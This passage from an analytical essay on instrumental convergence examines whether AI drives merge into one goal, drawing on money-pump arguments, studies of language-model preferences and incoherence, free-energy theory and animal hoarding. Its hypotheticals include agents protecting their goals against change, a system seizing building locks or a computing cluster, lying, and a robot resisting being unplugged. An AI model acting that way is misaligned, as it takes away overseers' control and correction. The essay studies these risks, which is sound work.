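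An agent that maximises the first total judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to protect them. An agent that maximises the second would want to switch immediately to values very easy to satisfy. Southan does not adopt the second model, since he claims only that giving up a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, not that it satisfies anything. An assessor can still use the distinction by asking of each drive whether the agent would act now to keep it from fading.

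The timing argument changes forecasts less than it may seem. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says he isn't predicting what agents will do. He also accepts that AI systems may have goals they want to protect, but thinks showing this requires assumptions about what those systems are like, which the general thesis was meant to avoid.

Incomplete preferences also weaken an agent's motive to keep its goals, but in a different way. Suppose the archive system already owns the building next door and has to choose a use for it, and someone offers to make preservation the system's only goal. Without the change, it would choose a use at random, which scores 5 on both functions. With the change, it would certainly build the cold store, which scores 10 on one function and 0 on the other. Since the change is better on one function and worse on the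 other, the system may permissibly accept or resist it. If the change would instead make it abandon the building, which scores 0 on both functions, it has a reason to resist. The system will therefore defend its preferences against changes that are worse on every function, but it may allow someone to fill a gap in them. The risk that others would exploit the gap could give it a reason to agree.

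## Judging whether many drives will merge into one goal

A description of an agent's drives helps to forecast its later behaviour only if the drives stay the same. The archive system has no fixed trade-off between preservation and access, but it might acquire one if other agents exploit this gap in its preferences, or through its own planning or further training.

### Trading down to a worse cold store

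The best-known pressure towards a single scale comes from money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together leave it worse off. Call the plain cold store *A*, the same store with an extra shelf *A*+, and the reading room *B*. The archive system prefers *A*+ to *A* but ranks neither against *B*. If it has *A*+, it may trade it for *B* and then trade *B* for *A*. It has then lost the extra shelf, even though it knew about both offers in advance and could have refused them.

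Elliott Thornley, who proposed giving AI systems such gaps on purpose, replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the system's preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up *A*+, it refuses *A* and keeps *B*. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred *A* to *B*.

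Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down *X* in order to choose later between *Y* and *Z*. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if it prefers *Y* to *Z* and the rule forbids *Y* because *Y* is worse than *X*. But then, by transitivity, *Z* is also worse than *X*, so an agent that foresaw this would have taken *X*.

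The rule helps the translator much less. On Tuesday morning, when she wants the booth back, the rule requires her to stay at the common table, because paying a second fee would leave her worse off than if she had never switched. But by then she prefers the booth even after the fee, so following the rule means acting against her preferences. Thornley's proof does not cover her, because her preferences change between trades. An agent with a stable gap can avoid exploitation without giving anything up, but an agent with shifting weights has to override whichever drive is strongest at the time. The risk of exploitation therefore pushes agents with shifting weights towards a single scale more strongly than it pushes agents with gaps.

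### What the theorems establish

Defenders of coherence arguments often cite theorems to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Thornley argues that none of these theorems shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, proves that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

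A critic in the comments replied with a theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and never loses money overall by making a series of switches that ends where it began, then its preferences can't be circular, as those of Omohundro's traveller are. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic had already noted that his theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every switch, and fixed prices. He also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because one must first argue that AI systems will have goals.

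In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley replies that Gustafsson assumes completeness in arguing for the other three. Even if rationality does require all four, an AI system might not satisfy them.

Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) lists the three claims that the argument needs: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales holds that all three are false. Each might fail for a simple reason. A system might accept small losses if preventing them took more effort than it saved. Thornley's rule prevents losses without supplying a utility function. And someone who knows only that an agent maximises expected utility can't tell whether it will deliver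 milk or count paperclips.

### Committees that make deals

John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?*, he proposed modelling a system with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function. The archive system would be a committee with one member for preservation and one for access, either of whom could veto a change. It would keep whichever building it had already planned, whether a cold store or a reading room. Nobody could exploit the committee, but no single ranking of the two buildings would explain its choices.

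Wentworth reconsidered his position in *Why Not Subagents?* after an objection from Nate Soares, who describes their disagreement in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Subagents can make contracts as well as trade goods. As Wentworth reads the objection, they will agree on contracts that fill the gaps in the group's preferences, and the group will become a utility maximiser.

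In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth considered only a "myopic veto rule", which turns down any trade that one of the utility functions ranks below what the system already has. Suppose the archive system has the plain cold store and can trade it for the reading room, then trade that for the cold store with the extra shelf. The preservation member vetoes the first trade, so the committee never gets the shelf. A contract would let the committee get it, but so would looking one trade ahead, which doesn't remove the gap in the system's preferences.

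Looking ahead can create its own pressure, though. Suppose that next year the town will let the archive choose between the reading room and a cold store, which is equally likely to be the better one or the plain one. The table compares a system that tosses a coin in either case with one that plans to take the better cold store if it is offered and the reading room otherwise.

| Outcome | Tossing a coin | Planning ahead |
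|---|---|---|
| Better cold store | 25% | 50% |
| Plain cold store | 25% | 0% |
| Reading room | 50% | 50% |

The plan is better on every utility function in the system's set, since it only replaces plain cold stores with better ones. Thornley's rule allows the coin tosses, because a system that ends up with the plain cold store never turned down the better one. But a system that follows the plan acts as if it ranked the reading room between the two cold stores, so its drives have merged, at least for this decision.

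So Wentworth's second position has some merit even without vetoes or traders. But the pressure is only as strong as the gain, which here is a one in four chance of a shelf. It also affects only choices that the system plans together, so a system that makes each decision separately may never detect the loss.

Training can have a similar effect on a system that doesn't plan. If trainers score everything with one reward function, a system that trades preservation against access at different rates on different days will tend to score lower. But trainers can also reward varied behavior, as Thornley and his colleagues did when they trained agents to vary how long they ran. So whether training merges a system's drives depends partly on what its trainers reward.

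### Do models' stated preferences fit one scale?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models fit a single scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made the models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

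They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average from one answer to the next. Let *d* be the average utility of one outcome minus that of another, and let *s*² be the sum of their variances. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the language model chooses the first outcome with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

A utility function fitted the answers of larger language models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60%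 of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with non-coercive power, and that correlation did not change with scale. Most larger models came to strongly disfavour coercive power, though a few capable ones did not. So in this experiment, preferences became more coherent without becoming more favourable to power.

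A good fit does not show that the models have complete preferences, because the formula can also fit choices between options that a model hasn't ranked. Suppose *A* has a mean of 0 and *A*+ a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while *B* has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula predicts that the model will choose *A*+ over *A* almost every time, but *A*+ over *B* only 53% of the time and *A* over *B* 47% of the time. We would expect the same pattern from an agent that hasn't ranked *B* against either. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model as indifferent if it always picks the answer labelled "A", whatever order the options are in. But to distinguish indifference from a missing ranking, they would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it.

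Another of their results is evidence against a single lasting scale. GPT-4o's preferences between money now and money later fit a hyperbolic discount curve, and such curves fit larger models better. Suppose a sum *n* months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) of its face value. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, because the later payment is worth $923 to it. If both payments are delayed by two years, they are worth $294 and $324, so it prefers the larger one. If it still has the same curve two years later, it will then prefer the $1,000 and would pay to switch to it, much as the translator does.

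Critics have focused on how the models interpreted the questions. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic reran part of the work with options that stated who would die as well as who would be saved, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. A commenter on a later rerun, *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, thinks the models' ethical preferences are reasonably consistent, but that their size and probably their direction change with the framing. Mazeika and colleagues had tested other languages, typos, different labels and long passages of unrelated code, and the utilities hardly changed. These tests don't answer the critics, because none of them made the meaning of the question clearer.

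### Whether the preferences move anything

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) tested whether preferences of this kind affect what models do. The experimenters first elicited preferences from seven models by the same method. They then asked each model to write an entry for a competition and told it that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The four tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models judged the results.

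No model wrote reliably better on any task when offered an outcome it had ranked highly than when offered one it had ranked low. The models could have written better, because telling them to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks. They also read the sponsor's offer, since they wrote worse when the prize was something harmful, such as research into bioweapons.

This is good evidence that coherent answers about preferences don't have to reflect drives. But the preferences may still have some influence. A conscientious translator may work equally hard for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, but still choose the first if she can take only one job. One commenter pointed to a study in which models' reported motivation matched the tasks they chose. The experimenters replied that they had kept the task the same and varied only the outcome.

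### How consistently models go wrong

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. They divided its error into bias, which is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

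Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the archive should stay at 18 degrees. One controller averages 21 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, so its error is 9 + 1 = 10 and its error-incoherence is 10%. A better controller averages 18.1 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, but its error-incoherence is 90%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though accuracy was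 about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

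*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a nearly perfect system can score as highly incoherent, as the better controller does. It also objects that error-incoherence held steady or fell with size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about length. More answers to a question can look plausible after a long chain of reasoning than after a short one, so the scatter may come from the questions and not from the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

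A commenter on the first of these critiques argues that an agent can become more capable without its drives merging. Someone who crams a textbook can solve new problems without connecting them to anything else they know, and people keep taking up projects that serve no common purpose as they become more capable. Another commenter replies that AI companies are deliberately training systems to stay coherent over long tasks. They are, but this training is stronger evidence that a system will hold to a goal within a task than that it will bring the same goal to every task. A builder, for example, can finish one long project after another for different clients without having a goal that unites them.

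### Two meanings of coherence

The evidence that models' preferences become more coherent as they grow is compatible with the evidence that their errors sometimes become less so, because the two studies measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers to find a ranking of many outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues measure how much repeated attempts at one task differ. A chess player who wants only to win but blunders at random has a perfectly coherent goal and high error-incoherence, while a heater stuck at 21 degrees has no error-incoherence even though it has no goal. A larger model could therefore have a clearer ranking of outcomes and still fail erratically at hard tasks.

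Neither measure shows whether a system's drives have merged. To judge that, an assessor needs to know whether the system makes the same trade-offs in different contexts when its choices have consequences. Three tests, repeated at several stages of training or use, would help.

| Test | Drives still separate | Drives merging |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly improve one of two options that the system chooses between arbitrarily | The choice often stays arbitrary | Smaller and smaller improvements settle it |
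| Offer the same choice in two contexts, with a fee for changing it | The system pays to switch and pays to switch back | It stops paying |
| Measure how it trades one drive against another in one kind of work, then forecast its choices in another | The forecast fails | The forecast succeeds |

A system could pass any one of these tests without weighing its drives on a common scale. For example, it might stop paying fees because it had learned Thornley's rule or because one drive had become dormant. If it passed all three in tasks unlike those used in training, the results would be much harder to explain without a common scale.

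If the drives are merging, the assessor also has to find out what goal they are merging into. The gap in the archive system's preferences permits it to take control of the building's locks instead of renting storage. With a single weight *w* on preservation, renting is worth 6 + *w* and taking the locks is worth 2 + 7*w*, so the system would take the locks only if *w* settled above two thirds. The original range ran from 0.3 to 0.7, so most of the weights it could settle on would rule out taking the locks. The laboratory system is harder to predict. With constant weights, it would abandon fewer of its plans to seize the computing cluster, but its inhibition against lying would always be active when a plan required it to lie.

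## Checking a goal-free case: agents that minimise surprise

The laboratory and archive systems had drives for particular things, such as accurate records or old documents. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain, includes no such drives. According to the principle, living things act to avoid sensations that are improbable for them. If agents like this take control of their surroundings, an agent can seek control even when nobody has given it a goal that control would serve.

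### Surprise and free energy

Surprise here is a measure of improbability, not a feeling. If an agent's model *m* gives an observation *o* the probability *p*(*o* | *m*), its surprise, measured in units called nats, is

$$-\ln p(o \mid m)$$

An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats.

An agent often can't calculate its surprise exactly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate its free energy, which is never lower than its surprise. As *Brain activity and cognition* explains, free energy is surprise plus a measure of how far the agent's beliefs about the cause of its sensations, *q*(*c*), are from the beliefs its model would justify:

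$$F = -\ln p(o \mid m) + D_{KL}\big[q(c)\,\|\,p(c \mid o, m)\big]$$

The last term is zero when the beliefs match and positive when they don't. Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle that had a 20% chance under its model, so its surprise is 1.61 nats. Given the rustle, the model implies a 60% chance of a fox and a 40% chance of wind. If the rabbit believes exactly that, its free energy is also 1.61. If it is 90% sure it heard the wind, its free energy is 2.16. Better perception can bring the rabbit's free energy down to its surprise but no lower. To reduce the surprise itself, the rabbit has to change its model or act, for example by moving somewhere quieter.

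### The dark room

It seems an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation. Thornton, as the information theorist, says that if an agent's probabilities are just the frequencies of its raw sensations, the nearest dark room will always be the best choice.

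Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. Suppose an animal's model expects light 90% of the time. Each step in darkness then has a surprise of 2.30 nats, compared with 0.11 in the light. A hundred steps in the dark room add up to 230 nats, and a hundred outside add up to 11, so the animal leaves. An animal with the opposite expectations would stay, and Friston points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves.

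With the same numbers, an animal that spent 90% of its time in the light, as its model predicts, would average 0.33 nats of surprise per step. It would average less if it never entered the dark. Minimising surprise can therefore lead an agent to seek its model's most probable state more often than the model predicts. A model that predicted light by day and darkness by night would not have this effect.

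Thornton worries that the reply allows almost any behaviour. He imagines four surprise-minimising robots with cameras at a football ground. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects checked textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth, which understands football, realises that the blob is an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot whose model best fits its environment. The philosopher Andy Clark objects that we would first have to specify the robots' job and how long they have to do it.

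An assessor who knows only that an agent minimises surprise has the same difficulty, and can't tell whether it will take control of its surroundings, ignore them or run away.

### Expectations that change and expectations that don't

The animal in the dark room might get used to the dark. Suppose its expectation of light comes from ten past observations, nine light and one dark, and it updates the count at each step. If someone shuts it in the dark for 80 steps, the count becomes nine light and 81 dark. Darkness now has a surprise of 0.11 nats and light 2.30, so the animal will stay even if the door is open. If it had been free to choose from the start, it would have stayed in the light, because the total surprise over those 80 steps would have been 2.3 nats in the light and 27 in the dark.

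Friston's reply therefore works best if some expectations are hard to change through learning. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* suggests that natural selection has given animals some of their expectations, such as that of not being dehydrated. But an expectation that no evidence can change looks very much like a desire.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, make this point against predictive processing, a family of theories on which the mind mainly aims to minimise its prediction errors. On these theories, a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking and then makes the prediction true. But she could also remove the error by predicting that she won't drink, which may be easier than finding water. Treating the first prediction as unrevisable doesn't seem to solve the problem, because people do stop drinking when they fast or learn that the water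 is unsafe. Hunger wouldn't make her leave the dark room either, since she can correctly predict that she will get hungrier and then die.

Sun and Firestone also doubt that people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay in them. They compare this idea to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Such an explanation is either false or so flexible that it would fit anything people did.

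The mathematics supports the charge that fixed expectations are desires under another name. Minimising the total of −ln *p*(*o*) is the same as maximising the total of ln *p*(*o*), which is an ordinary reward function. In the example, light has a reward of −0.11 and darkness −2.30. We can also go the other way. For any reward function *r* over a finite set of observations, we can define the expectations

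$$p(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}$$

An agent that minimises surprise under these expectations makes the same choices as one that maximises *r*, if every course of action lasts the same length of time. We could turn the chess robot into a surprise minimiser by giving it a fixed expectation of winning, and it would still resist being unplugged.

In their published reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark largely accept the identification and see no essential difference between goals and predictions. They think people leave dark rooms because they optimistically predict that they will be fed and active. Predictions vary in precision, meaning the confidence the agent places in them. A hunger striker's ideals temporarily have more precision than her expectation of being fed. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds that she isn't, she lowers her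 expectations, and a prediction that had guided her like a goal becomes more like a belief.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction is a day alone, not a feast. They also point out that people can act to prevent what they pessimistically predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash, though minimising prediction error should lead her to drink more. A defender of surprise minimisation could say that this prediction has too little precision to drive action. But then precision separates the predictions we try to fulfil from those we merely believe, just as the distinction between desire and belief used to.

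### Adding curiosity

Another reply is that leaving the dark room increases surprise now but reduces it later, because the agent learns about the world. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, say that agents must therefore minimise expected free energy, which applies to whole courses of action. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives a formula that we can write as

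$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_C(o)\right] - \text{expected information gain}$$

Here *p<sub>C</sub>* is the distribution of observations the agent prefers, and the information gain is how much an observation would change its beliefs about the state of the world. The agent favours plans with a low *G*. Suppose it prefers to see light 90% of the time and can either stay where it is or look into another room.

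| Option | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a lit room | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Look into a room that is 90% likely to be lit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Look into a room that is 50% likely to be lit | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Stay in a dark room | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The agent would rather look into a room that is probably lit than stay in one that is certainly lit, but it won't look into a room that is as likely to be dark as lit. Once it knows what a room contains, looking again yields no information, so it stops exploring unless the world changes or there are more rooms.

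Seth and colleagues say that this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), an earlier paper by three of the four (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley), shows that it comes from how expected free energy is defined. The definition subtracts the expected information gain, which gives the formula an information-seeking term. The more natural way to extend free energy into the future has no such term. An assessor should therefore treat curiosity as a drive that someone has added, not as a consequence of avoiding surprise.

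Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't say how far ahead people minimise expected free energy. They add that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip even though she has little time left to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

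### What surprise-minimising learners did

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested a learner that starts most games with no expectations. It builds a model of the states it has seen during the current game, and its reward for each new state is the logarithm of that state's probability under the model. In Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been empty on 90% of past boards, the surprise (negative log probability) is 0.11 if it stays empty and 2.30 if it is filled.

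Since blocks keep falling, the learner can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly, matching a learner rewarded directly for not losing. Learners that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks and did worse over time. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained to minimise surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

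In these cases the learner gained control, though nobody had told it to clear rows or keep its balance. At first, however, it tended to end each Doom game as soon as possible, because a new game would begin in a familiar state. In Tetris, it quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues made the Doom player invulnerable during training and let each Tetris episode continue on a fresh board after a loss.

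The Tetris case bears on the claim that survival is a convergent means, because an agent that minimises surprise can benefit from losing early. Each step's reward is at most zero, so ending the game spares the agent any later surprise. Friston can say that death is surprising for an animal whose model expects it to be alive, but the Tetris learner had no such expectation. It learned to keep playing well only once losing no longer let it avoid further surprise.

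In a maze called HauntedHouse, the learner combined control with retreat, acting skilfully to reach a quiet room. Enemies chase the learner, and doors in changing positions lead to the room, which the enemies can't enter. The learner found the room only after the experimenters added a bonus for exploring. It then learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the game in return for much less later.

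How much the surprise minimiser differed from random play depended heavily on the game. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states each player saw, which is the player's average surprise under an accurate model. In Tetris, it was 17.1 for random play and 5.2 for the surprise minimiser. In the Atari game Berzerk, it was 180.0 and 177.1, and in River Raid it was slightly higher for the surprise minimiser than for random play. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little new happens unless the player acts. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this limit with an agent that learns to minimise or maximise surprise, depending on which lets it change its surroundings more.

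Berseth and colleagues also gave the Tetris learner a starting memory that contained a board they wanted it to build, such as a checkerboard. The learner then arranged its blocks to resemble that board. This is direct evidence that expectations planted in its memory can work like goals.

None of these games let the learner store resources or influence anything outside the game, so the results are about control of its immediate surroundings and don't show whether it would keep accumulating resources if it could.

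### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its later sensations. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as a channel capacity, the term engineers use for the maximum rate at which a noisy line can carry messages:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

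*A* is the agent's action, *S* is what it senses later, and *I* measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent whose actions have no effect has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably choose among *N* distinguishable states has log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Unlike Turner's measure of power, empowerment doesn't average over possible goals.

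An agent that maximises empowerment and one that minimises surprise can prefer different outcomes. The table shows four rooms, each with a lamp, and an agent accustomed to its current room.

| Room | Surprise per step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is always on | 0 nats | 0 bits |
| The agent has a working switch | 0 nats if it leaves the switch alone | 1 bit |
| The lamp flickers at random and has no switch | 0.69 nats | 0 bits |
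| The lamp flickers until the agent uses a switch | 0.69 nats before, 0 after | 1 bit |

The surprise minimiser benefits from a switch only when the lamp flickers. The empowerment maximiser benefits from one in either case, even if it will never use it, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. It also has no set level of empowerment at which to stop, though each extra bit of empowerment requires twice as many distinguishable states.

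An agent built to maximise empowerment has control as its final goal, so its control-seeking is not evidence of instrumental convergence. However, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) suggests that many drives that help organisms survive share a theme of being in control. If so, an animal might want control for its own sake, as Turner thinks a trained robot might come to want power.

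### When control is better than retreat

Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that builds a shelter from changing weather. Suppose the weather causes it 1.5 nats of surprise an hour. Building takes 20 hours at 3 nats an hour, because the work is unfamiliar, and life in the shelter then has a surprise of 0.1 nats an hour. Over *T* hours, building and living in the shelter add up to

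$$20 \times 3 + 0.1(T - 20) = 58 + 0.1T$$

This is less than the 1.5*T* of staying outside if the robot looks more than about 41 hours ahead. But if a nearby cave takes 3 nats to reach and has a surprise of 0.2 nats an hour, the shelter is better than the cave only if the robot looks more than 550 hours (about 23 days) ahead.

Surprise minimisation therefore favours control when the surroundings are disturbed, quiet refuges are scarce or unreliable, and the agent looks far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the effort. It favours retreat when the agent can easily find a quiet place, get used to its situation or end the episode. Once the robot has its shelter, further control can reduce its surprise by at most 0.1 nats an hour, so it has little reason to take over the rest of the mountain. It would have more reason if neighbours kept breaking in, because it could then reduce its surprise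 by controlling them.

Even the learner that starts with no expectations has one final goal, because it ranks everything by total surprise. Berseth and colleagues include its memory in the description of its state, so a single fixed reward function can score all its choices. An observer looking for a particular outcome that it wanted, such as a favourite board or room, would not find one.

Expectations about particular outcomes amount to final goals to the extent that they resist evidence. An assessor could test this by keeping an agent for a long time in conditions it does not expect, with a way out that takes some effort. If the agent settles down, as the animal did after 80 steps in the dark, its expectation was mostly a belief. If it understands the conditions and still keeps working to get out, its expectation is functioning as a goal.

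## Using hoarding, territory and rank in animals as evidence

The games that tested surprise minimisation gave the learner nothing to store. Animals can store food, hold territory and fight for rank, and many of their drives are satiable. A jay that has eaten enough stops eating, but it often carries off the remaining food and hides it. This suggests that satiable drives do not remove the motive to accumulate.

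### One store or many

Bees and hamsters store their food in a single place, which biologists call larder hoarding. Many tits and chickadees are scatter hoarders and hide each item or small group of items in a different place. According to *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, scatter hoarding is typical of animals that can't defend a central store.

A single store is easier to remember, as *A Game of Hide and Seek* points out, but a thief who finds it can take more. Suppose two squirrels each store 1,000 nuts and need 700 to survive the winter. One keeps its nuts in an unguarded larder, which thieves have a 20% chance of emptying. The other hides each nut separately, and thieves have an independent 20% chance of finding each one. Both squirrels lose 200 nuts on average, but the first starves in one winter out of five, while the second almost always has about 800 nuts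 left. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, a study of red squirrels, notes that spacing stores further apart can reduce theft but takes more energy.

Theft also makes it hard to tell whether an animal stores more than it needs. If the second squirrel needed 900 nuts, it would have to hide 1,125 to have 900 left on average, and more to be safe, just as the weather station needed spare batteries. Even a large hoard may be necessary. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* says that Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers survive a long, harsh season mainly on food they stored in the previous one, so they need to store several months' food. To show that they hoard to excess, a biologist would have to measure how much food is left uneaten in spring after theft and decay, and compare it with a sensible safety margin.

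Other animals survive shortages without a hoard. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* lists alternatives including migrating, living off body fat, hibernating and stealing from animals that hoard. Someone who knew only that an animal had to survive the winter could predict that it would prepare for the shortage somehow, but not that it would hoard food.

### Habit and foresight

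The chess robot works out that money will be useful, but an animal might hoard only because it has inherited a drive to hide food, and would do so even if the food were no use later.

Much of the evidence points to an inherited drive to hoard. Black-capped chickadees hoard more when the days get shorter. Scrub-jays with no food to hide will hide stones. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* reports that scrub-jays store food even when recovering it never rewards them. In its own experiments, the birds could recover their food after delays ranging from seven minutes to 49 hours, and they showed no preference for the shorter delays. They may value all these delays equally, or they may not represent delays at all.

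The best-known evidence for planning comes from experiments that Raby, Clayton and colleagues published in 2007. *Time in mind* describes how eight scrub-jays learned that they would get breakfast if they woke up in one room but not in another. During this training, their food was powdered, so they couldn't store it. Then, one evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them whole items. The birds hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast, where they would need them, and 5.4 in the other. They were not hungry at the time, and they had never had a chance to learn that storing food in the room without breakfast would help them.

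*Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment, in which the jays were given peanuts for breakfast in one room and kibble in the other. They tended to store in each room the food they would not get there. This is harder to explain as a general urge to hide food wherever they have been hungry, since both rooms provided breakfast.

A simpler rule could still produce both results. A bird that stored more of a food wherever that food had been scarce would choose the right room without imagining the next morning. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* adds that researchers have found this kind of planning in scrub-jays but not in Canada jays, and that some findings on animal planning have failed to replicate. Researchers also dispute whether jays can anticipate wanting something they don't want now. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent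 Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis argue that they can't, because the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

Habit and learning probably both affect hoarding. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, report that jays store less of a food if they repeatedly find it spoiled or stolen. Jays have also been found to go on storing without reward, and the difference may be how much choice they have. Jays with only one food and one hiding place keep storing at the same rate even if they are never rewarded, but when they have several foods or places, they soon abandon the ones that fail. Learning therefore seems to affect what they hide and where more than whether they hide anything.

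The details of a hoard can therefore show good judgement without showing that the animal judged hoarding to be worthwhile. The jay's drive to hide food resembles the power-seeking shard in Turner's diamond story.

### When land is worth defending

Animals also acquire resources by keeping others away. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the biologist Jerram Brown argued that the kind of territory a species defends depends on whether animals are competing for something in short supply, and whether the benefits to an individual of defending it outweigh the time, energy, lost opportunities and risk of injury. He called the second condition economic defendability.

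Brandt's cormorants feed at sea, where no bird could keep others away from the fish. However scarce the fish become, a cormorant defends only its nest and the few feet around it. Sage grouse could drive rivals away from food on land, but the population Brown discusses had enough food for every bird during the breeding season, so guarding it would have wasted energy. The males instead defend small display areas where females come to choose a mate.

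Cormorants don't defend the fish they need to survive, so usefulness alone doesn't predict what animals will defend. The value claim, that a resource is useful, therefore doesn't establish the pursuit claim, that an agent will try to secure it. In Brown's theory, whether an animal defends a useful resource depends on competition for it and on the time, energy and risk that defence takes.

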